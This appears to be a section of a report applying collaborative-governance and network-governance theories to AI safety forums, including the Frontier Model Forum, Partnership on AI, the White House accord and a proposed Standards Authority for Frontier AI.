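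A history of conflict usually makes people suspicious, and suspicious people bargain dishonestly, which gives the others good reason to be suspicious too. But when a conflict reaches a deadlock that is hurting both sides, they may decide to talk because nothing else has worked. Ansell and Gash therefore expect old enemies to collaborate only if they depend heavily on each other or if somebody works to repair their relations.

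People who trust one another and share values may still fail to collaborate because each finds it easier to act alone. Trust among a few can even hinder a wider forum. In a survey of environmental groups in the San Francisco Bay Area, Ansell found that tightly knit cliques were less likely to favor collaborative strategies. If something similar holds for AI, close ties among the six firms in the Frontier Model Forum could make them less interested in working with charities and universities elsewhere.

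### From conversation to commitment

Ansell and Gash describe the process as a cycle. A hypothetical forum, in which four AI developers and two charities want a common way to report jailbreaks, illustrates how the cycle is supposed to work.

The members first have to talk face to face. An engineer who assumed that a rival company hides its failures may change her mind after hearing her counterpart there describe one in detail. Ansell and Gash consider such conversations necessary for collaboration but not sufficient, since a bad meeting can confirm members' prejudices.

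If the conversations go well, people begin to trust each other enough to take risks. The engineer might admit to a weakness her company hasn't fixed. Building this trust takes a long time where relations have been hostile, and Ansell and Gash advise anyone who can't commit that much time not to start.

Trust makes commitment possible. A company may attend meetings without being committed, to keep an eye on the others or because membership looks respectable. It is committed only when it believes that bargaining in good faith is the best way to get what it wants. Ansell and Gash give the example of a property developer who decides that negotiating with environmentalists is the best way to get his houses built. Commitment still carries a risk, because members have to be willing to accept a result before they know what it will be. In the made-up forum, an AI developer might have to adopt a reporting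 format that suits its rival's software better than its own.

Members also have to accept that the process is theirs. In a study of sea urchin harvesting, divers thought they were helping the fishery staff, while the staff expected the divers to lead on some questions. A forum can lose a lot of time to this kind of misunderstanding, even when everyone acts in good faith.

Next, the members need to agree on what the problem is and what they can achieve together. They might decide, for example, to report only jailbreaks that work on more than one company's models. Then they need an early success, however small. If one company's report lets another block an attack in the first few months, members have a reason to come to the next meeting and say more there. Where relations have been bad, Ansell and Gash think these small wins are especially important, and that a group that can't foresee any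 should probably not begin.

In a survey of American and Australian groups, members' commitment ranked as the most important factor in making collaboration easier. This is limited evidence, because people in a group that is going well are likely to describe its members as committed.

### What the model implies about leaving

Ansell and Gash's second proposition is that when participants can pursue their goals alone in another venue, collaboration will work only if they see themselves as highly dependent on one another. A developer that can write its own safety policy, make its own agreement with CAISI and take its own case to Congress has several such venues.

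A stronger member can reach more of its goals alone, so on this view the leading company should lose interest first. Ansell and Gash also cite an argument that parties who think their power is growing won't want to commit themselves. The contribution game suggested watching the company just behind the leader instead. Both arguments could be right, since the first is about needing the forum and the game is about profiting from betrayal.

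Engagement probably also varies by subject. A company can study its own models without help, but it can't know about an attack on a rival unless the rival tells it. So it might stop sending people to a research group but keep reading every security warning.

New venues should draw people away from old ones. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up their Standards Authority, the model implies that they will put less into the Frontier Model Forum unless the two bodies offer them different benefits. Outsiders could check this by watching whether the Forum publishes less often and whether it loses staff to the Authority.

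Finally, a threat to leave can weaken commitment even if nobody carries it out. Ansell and Gash expect everyone's commitment to suffer when one participant seems ready to defect, because the others start making their own plans. Members may therefore begin to withdraw on a rumor, whereas in the contribution game they react only after a defection.

The two approaches differ most on whether a forum can do anything about all this. Ansell and Gash found many cases in which people came to see how much they depended on each other only by taking part. If so, b in the contribution game, the benefit that each member gets from a contribution, isn't entirely fixed in advance. Members may discover that it is larger than they thought, or that it is smaller, which would make them less likely to attend.

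### Emerson and colleagues' version

*An Integrative Framework for Collaborative Governance* (Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh, 2012) dropped the requirement that a public agency start the forum. Its definition covers any public decision-making or management that crosses boundaries between agencies, levels of government, or the public, private and civic spheres, as long as it serves a public purpose that the participants couldn't otherwise achieve. Partnership on AI, with its mixed membership, comes much closer to this definition than to Ansell and Gash's. The Frontier Model Forum probably still falls outside it, because all its members are from the private sphere.

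Emerson and colleagues name four drivers that can get a collaboration started. The first is a leader who can find support and resources without pushing a particular solution. The second is an incentive with real consequences, such as a crisis or a grant. The third is interdependence, and the fourth is uncertainty, because people who knew exactly what the problem was and how to solve it could act alone. At least one must be present, and a collaboration is more likely to start when more of them are.

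Once a collaboration has begun, they see three things strengthening one another:

- Principled engagement is the work done in meetings. Participants find out each other's interests and the relevant facts, agree on terms and tasks, argue openly, and make decisions.
- Shared motivation grows out of repeated good meetings. Trust leads people to understand one another, which makes the joint effort seem legitimate to them, and this in turn leads to commitment.
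- Capacity for joint action consists of the rules, leadership, knowledge and resources that the group needs to carry out what it decides.

Much of this resembles Ansell and Gash's cycle, but some of the changes are useful for AI safety forums. Ansell and Gash want participants to reach a shared understanding of the problem and their goals, while Emerson and colleagues ask only that participants understand and respect each other's positions, even where they disagree. That seems a more realistic aim for competing companies. Emerson and colleagues also think that face-to-face meetings help at the start but aren't always essential if there is little conflict. And because they treat capacity as a separate element, they can explain why a group that gets on well might still produce nothing, perhaps because nobody has time to write the test they all agreed on.

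Emerson and colleagues' propositions describe how collaboration begins and grows, so any prediction about why members leave has to be inferred by reversing them. A new law that settled which safety tests companies must run would remove some of the uncertainty that brought them together, and some might then stop coming. Emerson and colleagues expect such outside events to matter at any time, not only at the start. But a forum may not need the same things to survive as it needed to start. Ten years of trust might hold members together after the original crisis has passed, which would be consistent with the four drivers.

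Stout, Bartels and Love, in *Clarifying Collaborative Dynamics in Governance Networks*, call the framework a good start but think it has too many parts and lacks clear concepts. They also point out that the people who manage such networks come from hierarchical and competitive organizations, so they often struggle to get collaboration going. An AI company's delegate is in much the same position, since she cooperates one day a month with firms she competes against the rest of the time.

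### Huxham and Vangen on trust and inertia

Both of these models draw on the work of Chris Huxham and Siv Vangen, two management researchers who asked how partners can begin to trust each other before they have a reason to. In their trust-building loop, partners need only enough confidence to take a small risk, which might come from a partner's reputation, past dealings or a written agreement. If they achieve a modest aim together, they trust each other slightly more and can try something harder. If they fail, they are less willing to take the next risk.

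This is more encouraging for rivals than a theory in which trust has to come first. Two AI companies could begin by exchanging warnings about attacks that are already public, and move on to unfixed weaknesses only if neither has misused the first exchange. But the loop depends on goals that can be divided into small steps. According to Ansell and Gash, Vangen and Huxham accept that small wins may not suit partners with ambitious aims that are hard to divide, and suggest that such partners explore early on what their collaboration could be worth as a whole. A forum that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has both kinds of aim, because it can count the warnings it sends but can't show its members that it has prevented a catastrophe.

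Huxham and Vangen also named a common problem, collaborative inertia, in which joint work produces very little, moves very slowly, or succeeds only after painful effort. Their account suggests that members will lose interest when results fall short of their expectations, even if they have no better venue and nobody has cheated.

Members that lose commitment may not leave. A large company can stay on the membership list by paying dues and sending a junior employee for an afternoon, while resigning might attract bad publicity. A loss of commitment is therefore likely to show up first in who attends and what they contribute, and it might not show up in the number of members at all.

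### Partnership on AI and synthetic media

*Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence about how such meetings work in AI. It examines two Partnership on AI projects on synthetic media, meaning realistic images, video or audio that AI has generated or significantly altered. In the first, Partnership on AI handled the governance of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build algorithms that recognize such material. The second produced the Synthetic Media Framework, voluntary guidance on transparency, consent, and responsible and harmful uses.

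Leibowicz counts 18 institutions that formally took part in at least one project, though her list has 19 names. The list includes three media organizations (the BBC, CBC and The New York Times), ten companies and six civil society bodies, among them WITNESS and the child-safety group Thorn. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part, so the case involves direct rivals. She interviewed 13 people from these institutions and, for comparison, ten North American and European policymakers who hadn't taken part.

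The interviewees agreed that the main danger was misrepresentation, including impersonation, rather than the use of AI itself. They thought that software for detecting fakes and methods for recording where a picture came from, such as watermarks, had serious limits but were worth pursuing. They also broadly agreed that labels showing only whether AI was involved give viewers too little information.

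This looks like the shared understanding in Ansell and Gash's cycle, but it may not have come from the meetings. Some of the policymakers, who had attended none of them, made the same complaint about labels. People who work on synthetic media may have reached similar conclusions from similar experience. Showing that the meetings made a difference would require knowing what the participants thought beforehand.

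They disagreed on other questions. Ten interviewees considered synthetic media harmful on balance, while eight wouldn't give a verdict. Leibowicz reports that four considered it beneficial, but her breakdown by sector adds up to five, which would bring the total to the full 23. One media participant came away from the first project thinking it would be unethical to deploy deepfake detectors at all, presumably because forgers can learn to evade them, whereas others wanted to keep improving the detectors. There was also tension over what labels should do, because audiences want to know whether something is real or fake, while the people who design the labels would prefer not to judge what it means.

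The sharpest dispute was over whether voluntary guidance achieves anything. One participant called it an important first step toward agreement and, later, legislation. Another, who works in industry and had helped with voluntary commitments, thought they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind, let alone collective action." The same person was surprised by how hard it was to get companies to agree on even a minimum. A participant from the media said one reason was that the companies that control screens jealously guard every inch of them. A standard label would take up some of that space, so these companies might not want to give it up even if they agreed about the problem.

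Trust came up in all the groups. The same media participant said that trust takes time to build, and that with enough of it, people can work on problems instead of defending corporate positions. A civil society participant wanted conversations to start early and keep going, so that people feel able to go beyond their institution's view. Another valued Partnership on AI's independence from any one member, but noted that it still had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy. Ansell and Gash would expect all of this.

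The effect of early results on commitment is harder to judge. Some institutions took part in both projects, and Leibowicz and a colleague later wrote up 11 cases of the framework in use. These could be small wins that kept people interested, or the work of organizations that would have stayed anyway.

Conditions got harder after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The press and governments wanted answers quickly, which left less time for the slow conversations that participants valued. Ansell and Gash had warned that collaboration is a poor way to make decisions in a hurry. One civil society interviewee also noticed a change in technology companies' willingness to make rules this way, partly because of threatened regulation and political pressure over online speech. Leibowicz doesn't say whether companies became more or less willing, but the context suggests less. In Ansell and Gash's cases,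 the threat of regulation usually leads people to take part. If it had the opposite effect here, companies may have decided that their time was better spent with lawmakers once a law was coming.

The case is also a rough test of Ansell and Gash's claim about alternative venues. In 2020, Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times led a separate initiative to attach signed information about origin to pictures and videos, which grew into an open technical standard. Adobe, Microsoft and The New York Times also took part in Partnership on AI's projects, so having another venue didn't keep them away. Perhaps they wanted a technical standard from one body and guidance on consent and harmful uses from the other. That would reconcile the case with the claim, but it would also make the claim hard to disprove, because people can nearly always find some difference between two venues after the fact.

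Leibowicz discloses that she has worked at Partnership on AI since it began, led both projects and knew several of her interviewees. Partnership on AI had no editorial control over the study. The more serious limitation for this report is that she didn't compare members who stayed with members who left, although she does cite the 2020 resignation of Access Now, a civil society group. Several people also declined interviews because of constraints from their employers, and companies that restrict what their staff can say may well be the less committed ones.

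### Do the models fit AI forums?

The forums behind these theories differ from AI forums in several ways at once.

| | Typical case behind Ansell and Gash's model | Forum for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One watershed, school system or local service | Often several countries |
| Public agency | Starts the forum and may decide alone if talks fail | Often absent |
| Members' relationship | Different interests in the same resource | Often direct competitors |
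| Other venues | Courts, legislatures, agencies | Company policies, separate deals with governments, other forums |
| Results | A plan, a permit, a restored stream | Guidance, tests, warnings, and accidents that don't happen |

Distance is probably the least important of these, since delegates can travel and Emerson and colleagues allow for virtual meetings. The absence of an agency matters more, because members then lose less by walking out. Governments can still frighten AI companies from outside, as Washington did when it shut down Fable 5. But that fear gives a company a reason to talk to the government, not necessarily to its competitors.

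Rivalry seems to be the most serious difference between AI safety forums and environmental negotiations. A property developer and an environmental group want different things from the same river, so they can trade. The developer builds fewer houses in return for a faster permit, and the group saves the wetland. Two AI companies want the same customers, so they have less to trade. Trust is supposed to grow when members admit their weaknesses, but a company that does so may lose a contract. Competition law also limits what the companies can discuss.

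Defenders of the models can reasonably reply that trust and small wins aren't specific to rivers. Ansell and Gash found the same patterns in cases ranging from policing and schools to health and job training. Their model also holds that even bitter opponents can collaborate if they need each other enough. AI developers do need each other in some respects, since the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models and one firm's accident could bring new rules for all of them. The synthetic media projects show that direct rivals can at least produce guidance together without a public agency in charge.

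This defense is convincing about the direction of the effects, since a broken promise is unlikely to make AI companies trust each other more, and early success is unlikely to drive them away. But it doesn't show that the effects are as large among rivals as among neighbors, and a company's decision to stay depends on their size. Two years of trust-building might settle a dispute over grazing but make no difference to a company that expects to lead the market within months.

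Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, saw no satisfying theory of how and when institutions should collaborate in governing powerful AI. They suggested learning from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where researchers have studied both disasters and organizations with very good safety records. They thought collaboration might help because a committee drawn from several institutions is less likely to take a risk that only one of them would accept. But they also worried about groupthink, in which members adopt the group's beliefs.

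Groupthink complicates the models in this section because a forum's members would experience it as success. They would trust each other, agree about the problem, enjoy the meetings and speak well of the process if a researcher asked. Such a forum might keep all its members for years while they all overlooked the same danger.

Better evidence could come from surveying participants before and after they collaborate, and from comparing separate collaborations under the same program, as Ansell and Gash suggested. AI forums offer some opportunities for this. The American AI Safety Institute, for example, had five working groups, one of them on synthetic content. Such groups have the same sponsor but different subjects and personalities, so a researcher with the attendance records could check whether companies kept sending senior people to the groups that had an early success and stopped sending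 them to the others.

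## Who runs the forum

Even companies that trust each other need somebody to call meetings, look after shared information and deal with governments. The forum may produce nothing if nobody does this work, but if one member does it, the others may suspect that member of running the forum for its own benefit. In *Modes of Network Governance* (2007), Provan and Kenis examine which arrangement works best in which circumstances. They study networks of three or more legally independent organizations that pursue a common goal alongside their own. Their definition covers most AI safety forums, but not a project between two laboratories.

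### Three ways to run a network

In a participant-governed network, the members run everything jointly, with no separate administrator. Provan and Kenis call this shared governance. Delegates may meet regularly or just keep in touch, and they have roughly equal power over the network's decisions, even if some come from much larger organizations. Investment banks sometimes work this way when they arrange financing for a single deal.

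In the second form, one member is the lead organization, which coordinates the main activities and makes the key decisions. This is common when a large manufacturer deals with many small suppliers. It also occurs in health care, where a hospital may run a network of local services because most patients pass through the hospital. The lead organization may pay for the administration itself or collect contributions from the other members.

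A network administrative organization is a separate body that exists only to run the network. It can be a single coordinator or have a director, an office and a board of members' representatives. The board decides strategy and leaves daily operations to the director. Governments or members set up these bodies, often as non-profits even when every member is a business.

Provan and Kenis think that four conditions determine which form is likely to work:

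| Form | Spread of trust | Number of members | Agreement on the network's goals | Need for network-level skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant-governed | Most members trust each other | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organization | Few members trust each other, but they trust the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Network administrative organization | Moderate, and members supervise the administrator | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

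The first condition is how many pairs of members trust each other, not how deeply they do. Six companies form 15 pairs. If 12 of these pairs trust each other, the companies can probably run a forum together. If only the five pairs that include company A trust each other, A can still lead, because the other companies deal mainly with A. A forum run by an administrator needs a number of trusting pairs somewhere in between, because the members have to supervise the administrator's director together.

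Joint management gets harder as a forum grows because the number of relationships rises much faster than the number of members. Twelve companies form 66 pairs, and 37 form 666. Provan and Kenis suggest that joint management works best with fewer than six to eight members. In a larger network, members tend to neglect important problems or spend too much time coordinating.

Agreement on goals means agreement about what the network is for. The members' own goals can differ, and this may even help, since organizations with the same purpose often compete and hesitate to share information. When members agree on little, a lead organization can still make decisions for them, though Provan and Kenis doubt that this lasts. Network-level skills are skills that the joint work requires and individual members may lack, such as resolving disputes, checking quality or dealing with a regulator.

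Provan and Kenis expect a network to be less effective the more of these conditions it fails to meet and the further it is from meeting them. They don't say how much each condition counts, so it is unclear what their model implies for a network with few members, little trust and a great need for specialist skills. Several AI forums may be like this.

### Three tensions

Even a suitable form leaves whoever manages the network with three tensions, and each form tends to favor one side of them.

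The first tension is between efficiency and inclusion, because decisions take longer when more members share in them. In jointly run networks, people often start out enthusiastic and then burn out. A few members end up doing most of the work, become frustrated and gradually take control. A lead organization saves everyone time, but the other members may lose interest, especially if the lead puts its own needs first. An administrator is a compromise that leans toward efficiency. Members decide the main questions and the administrator's staff do the rest, although members may come to see the staff as bureaucrats.

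Internal and external legitimacy can also conflict. Companies used to competing have to believe that working with rivals is a proper and useful way to do business. Governments and funders have to see the network as more than a few companies that occasionally meet. Joint management is better at convincing members, while a lead organization with an established reputation is better at convincing outsiders. An administrator has to convince both groups and usually works on one at a time.

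The last tension is between flexibility and stability. A jointly run network can change quickly as members come and go. The other two forms are more stable, which gives members time to learn one another's strengths and weaknesses. In earlier research on services for clients, Provan and a colleague found that stability was a major factor in a network's effectiveness, even when money was short.

Provan and Kenis expect members to leave or contribute much less if a network remains very inefficient or lacks legitimacy among its members for a long time. They also think jointly run networks may hand control to a lead organization or an administrator, and lead organizations may give way to administrators, but the reverse is unlikely. Administrators are the least likely to be replaced. If they are right, companies unhappy with an administrator may find it easier to leave than to take back control.

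### How far researchers have tested the model

Provan and Kenis developed these ideas from existing studies and their own observations and offered them as propositions for others to test. In a 2023 review, *Modes of network governance revisited*, Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues looked at what researchers had done with them since. They found 1,357 English-language journal articles that cited the original paper and kept the 184 that examined whole networks empirically.

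Of these 184 studies, 77 described a single case, 80 covered several cases and 27 used surveys. Only 42 followed networks over time. The other 142 looked at a single point in time, so it is hard to tell whether trust helped a jointly run network succeed or success made its members trust each other. Health and social care was the most common subject, with 68 studies, compared with 12 on manufacturing. Hospitals and charities sometimes compete for money, but few of them are in a race like the one between AI developers.

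Van den Oord and colleagues conclude that researchers still lack systematic evidence about which form works under which conditions. Kenis co-wrote both their review and the original article, so this conclusion doesn't come from a hostile critic. The review covers only studies that cite the original article, and researchers who found the model unhelpful may have been less likely to use it. The model's predictions about AI forums are therefore reasonable guesses, and it wouldn't be very surprising if a forum contradicted them.

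### Which form the AI forums take

Most of the main AI forums have a separate administrator:

| Forum | Who runs it | Form | Possible poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | An executive director and a board of member firms' representatives | Network administrative organization | Few members, who may not trust each other enough |
| Partnership on AI | Its own staff and board | Network administrative organization | Members may disagree about its goals |
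| MLCommons' AI safety work | MLCommons and its board | Network administrative organization | None obvious |
| NIST consortium | NIST | Lead organization | Very large membership |
| Signatories of the White House accord | The companies themselves, with some involvement by officials | Participant-governed, so far | Little trust and disagreement about regulation |

With six members in June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum was small enough for its members to run it jointly. But handling confidential warnings, funding research and dealing with Congress and federal agencies take skills and time that a part-time delegate from an AI company may not have. The model predicts that the Forum will keep its administrator, that it will be better at getting things done than at involving everyone, and that its attention will alternate between governments and its own members. The Forum's history so far fits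 the predicted direction of change, since four companies announced it together and it later hired a director.

Partnership on AI has many members of different kinds, so an administrator suits it well. Its main weakness is probably a lack of agreement on goals. Provan and Kenis describe networks whose members all agree that the network and its administrator are worth having but disagree about what the network should do. In such networks, the organizations on the board are usually committed, while the rest are less involved. Partnership on AI may have this problem too, as suggested by disagreement among people in the synthetic media projects about whether voluntary guidance achieves anything.

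NIST looks more like a lead organization than an administrator because it has its own work and issues the consortium's guidelines under its own name. It has the authority to attract a large membership and the staff to manage one. But the model predicts that many members will contribute little, since NIST makes the decisions. A company that belongs mainly to hear what the agency is planning may be happy with this arrangement for years.

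The White House accord is the closest thing to a jointly run forum of frontier developers. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord has no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise the companies. Six companies are few enough to manage, but Anthropic's chief executive wants binding laws, while Meta's has opposed new AI regulation. Under the model, such a group will either achieve little or pass control to someone else. The signatories' meeting with officials in December could begin that transfer of control if the White House starts to set the agenda.

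Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance may turn out to be a lead organization network, though it isn't clear who makes its decisions. Nvidia supplies chips to much of the industry, so the alliance somewhat resembles networks built around one large supplier. Companies may accept leadership from a supplier more readily than from a direct competitor.

### Why rivals prefer a separate administrator

Suppose six AI developers want to warn each other about weaknesses they haven't fixed yet. If one of them runs the forum, the other five have to send their most sensitive information to a competitor. The lead company also decides which problem the group works on first, and could choose the one that affects its own models most. If it loses interest or leaves, the others are left without an administrator. A separate body with no products avoids most of these problems.

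Businesses in other industries have made the same choice. Provan and Kenis mention two networks of wood-processing companies, each with a non-profit administrator, and a global accounting network run by a corporation created for the purpose. The companies' reasons are harder to establish than their choices, and they may also like the respectable appearance of a non-profit.

A lead organization has advantages too. It already has staff and a reputation, and it may fund the forum because it has the most to gain. Under the model, this form suits groups in which few members trust each other, provided they all trust the leader. AI developers don't seem to have such a leader, so they may end up with an administrator, even though that form works best under the model when members already trust each other moderately well.

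### How an administrator drifts away from its members

Governments and journalists want somebody to speak for the whole forum, so a good director spends a lot of time with them. This can help the members, who are more likely to stay committed to a body that outsiders take seriously. But the companies' own people lose contact with officials and funders and may feel sidelined. The members may also deal with each other less, because everything goes through the staff.

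The administrator may not notice the problem until it is serious. In an earlier study, Provan and Sherrie Human found that administrators paid attention to the side they had neglected only after a crisis of legitimacy. An AI forum could look successful from the outside, with its director testifying to legislators and publishing well-received reports, even though the members' engineers had stopped attending.

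A board of members' representatives is supposed to prevent this, but they are usually the most committed people and may not know how everybody else feels. This is probably less of a problem in a body the size of the Frontier Model Forum than in one with a hundred partners and a few board seats. Even in a small forum, a company's board representative may come from its policy department and have little idea whether its security engineers find the forum useful.

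### Sematech

Sematech, a consortium of American chip makers, is one of the best-known examples of competitors setting up a joint body. Fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987, when Japanese manufacturers were taking their market share. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, within limits of $1 million and $15 million a year. The Defense Department's research agency added about $100 million a year.

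The members chose a separate non-profit in Austin, Texas, to run the forum. It had its own chief executive and a board drawn from the member companies. The members also lent it employees, who made up about half of its technical staff and usually returned to their companies after a year or two. This probably helped keep the non-profit from drifting away from what the members needed, because these employees knew those needs and had careers to return to.

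Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995), in *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, developed a theory of how companies in the Sematech consortium came to cooperate from interviews, documents and observation. In their account, the consortium began in confusion about what it should do. A "moral community" then developed, in which people and companies helped the industry without expecting an immediate return. For example, IBM and AT&T gave Sematech some of their manufacturing processes. Rules and structures developed as conditions changed.

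This study is encouraging for AI forums, but it covers a single consortium that survived, and people in a successful organization may remember more generosity than there was. Sematech's members also shared foreign competitors and depended on the same struggling equipment suppliers. An American AI developer's closest competitors, by contrast, are likely to be in the forum with it.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared the research spending of Sematech members with that of other American chip companies. They estimated that membership led companies to cut their own research by about $300 million a year in total, which suggests that members were using shared results to avoid duplicating work. These savings are good value for chip makers, but in AI safety their value would depend on what the companies cut, since two laboratories that test the same model independently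 may find different dangers.

LSI Logic and Micron left Sematech in 1992, and Harris left soon after. By then, Sematech had moved from developing manufacturing processes to helping American equipment makers, and some companies complained that this wasn't what they had joined for. The other 11 members stayed, and the consortium later gave up its federal money, which had been its main outside funding. Sematech therefore lost members over a change of goals, as the model would predict, but it kept most of them through both changes.

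### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The model can be applied to the Authority before the outcome is known. The idea came from Hassabis's essay of 14 July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed an American standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

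This body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition for releasing a frontier model in the United States. If necessary, the body could also coordinate a slowdown, which would raise questions under competition law.

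Hassabis used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that makes and enforces rules for Wall Street, monitors markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and settles disputes. Member fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. American law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, so membership is not really voluntary.

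The plan seemed to move quickly at first. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Hassabis told Axios that he was hearing "very positive" noises from the administration and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

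The White House then drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the order stalled. 李, summarizing a report by The Information, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan, citing the same report, writes that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). According to 李, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The Authority may therefore be a step toward federal oversight as well as a substitute for it.

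The three companies were already talking. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that discussions had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. By late September, a working group was discussing the Authority's leadership and functions. As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would:

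- support testing by outside organizations before a model's release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- work out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some in the group thought it had too few resources for the growing workload. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

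| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | The SEC | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Money | Member fees | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Who must take part | Most brokerage firms, by law | Nobody at first, then anyone releasing a frontier model in the United States | Undecided |
| Means of enforcement | Can discipline firms and individuals | At first none, then passing tests as a condition of release | Not announced |

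An aggregator reported that the Authority had already launched, but the original story in The Information gave only a target date. By December, 11 weeks after Amodei's call, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article.

#### What the model predicts for the Authority

Three companies could run a small project jointly, and their talks seem to have begun that way. But incident reporting rules and auditor accreditation require permanent specialist staff, so the model would predict the move to a separate administrator. It is harder to judge whether the three trust each other enough to supervise a director together and accept decisions that may delay their own products.

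Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the views of three AI leaders in July, including Amodei and Hassabis. All three agreed that the industry needs standards, and they wanted the United States to set the terms and the rules to cover only the most powerful models. But Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day, while Hassabis preferred a body that started with voluntary testing.

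Their priorities still differed at the end of November, according to Ya Libnan. Amodei suggested that the law should require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the Paris Call but Google hadn't. These positions don't rule out a common standards body, but they suggest that the founders agree more about having one than about what it should do first, which is common in networks with administrators.

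The model's most pessimistic predictions are about membership. Meta and many open-source developers aren't expected to be part of the first round of assessments, though the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Leaving them out keeps the group small and fairly united, but it also supports the accusation by the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, reported in The Straits Times, that the leading laboratories are forming a cartel. Including them would make the Authority more credible to outsiders, but Zuckerberg's opposition suggests that it would also reduce agreement. If agreement fell far enough, the best structure under the model would be a lead organization, and Meta and Google seem unlikely to accept each other in that role.

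The choice of leaders may be an attempt to gain credibility without adding members. Candidates under discussion include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Some had not yet been approached at the time of the report. Well-known people from both parties could win over legislators, but they wouldn't necessarily make an engineer at OpenAI willing to tell Google about a weakness. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. His expertise would be valuable, but the other two founders might reasonably question his neutrality.

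The lack of government supervision also limits what FINRA's example can teach. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public, but a developer that leaves the Authority could keep selling its models unless customers or insurers insisted on the Authority's approval. Hassabis's original plan dealt with this by making the tests compulsory later, which only a government can do. Ya Libnan quotes Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

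Hassabis also wants some distance between the administrator and the companies. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would eventually create its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. In most networks, staff who stopped sharing their work with members would be a sign of drift, but a testing body has to keep its tests from members for them to be useful. It still needs those same companies to fund it and hand over their models. A company that fails a secret test can't check whether the test was fair, so if the Authority does its own testing, it will probably need a way for developers to challenge results without seeing the questions in advance.

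## Sponsors, champions and money

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could settle every detail of the Standards Authority's structure and still never open it. Somebody has to win over other companies, find money, and keep people working on the project when they have more urgent things to do. John Bryson and Barbara Crosby, who study public leadership at the University of Minnesota, divide this work between sponsors and champions. Sponsors have formal authority, prestige or money, and use these to back a forum without running it day to day. Champions keep the work moving through persuasion and effort, often with no authority over anyone involved.

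### What happens when one is missing

According to The Intersector Project's *Recruit a Powerful Sponsor or Champion*, a sponsor can offer prestige, contacts, resources and the power to bring people together. Champions supply ideas and persistence. They help people agree on what the problem is, compare solutions and push for the most promising one. In *The design and implementation of cross-sector collaborations*, Bryson, Crosby and Stone (2006) reviewed the research on partnerships between government, business and charities. They proposed that these partnerships are more likely to succeed if they have committed sponsors and have champions at many levels.

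*Integrative leadership and the creation and maintenance of cross-sector collaborations* (Crosby and Bryson, 2010) puts sponsors and champions at the center of its theory. Its example is MetroGIS, a project to share map data around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Randall Johnson, one of the project's champions, had been a local planner and a critic of the regional council's projections, so local planners listened when he argued for a regional solution.

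Bryson, Crosby and colleagues (2009), in *Designing and Managing Cross-Sector Collaboration*, used 26 interviews to follow a project in the same region in more detail. Economists had argued since the 1960s that drivers should pay more to use crowded roads at busy times. They were in effect champions of the idea, but they had no sponsor, and for over thirty years it got little further than feasibility studies and a few pilot projects. Officials doubted that it would work, and drivers objected to paying for roads that their taxes had already bought.

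Tyler Duvall, an assistant secretary of transportation who had started as a skeptic, helped win over Mary Peters, then head of the Federal Highway Administration, and in 2006 the secretary of transportation agreed too. Officials found about $120 million for demonstration projects. Congress then suspended its practice of reserving transport money for members' own projects, and the sum grew to $1.1 billion, which five urban regions shared.

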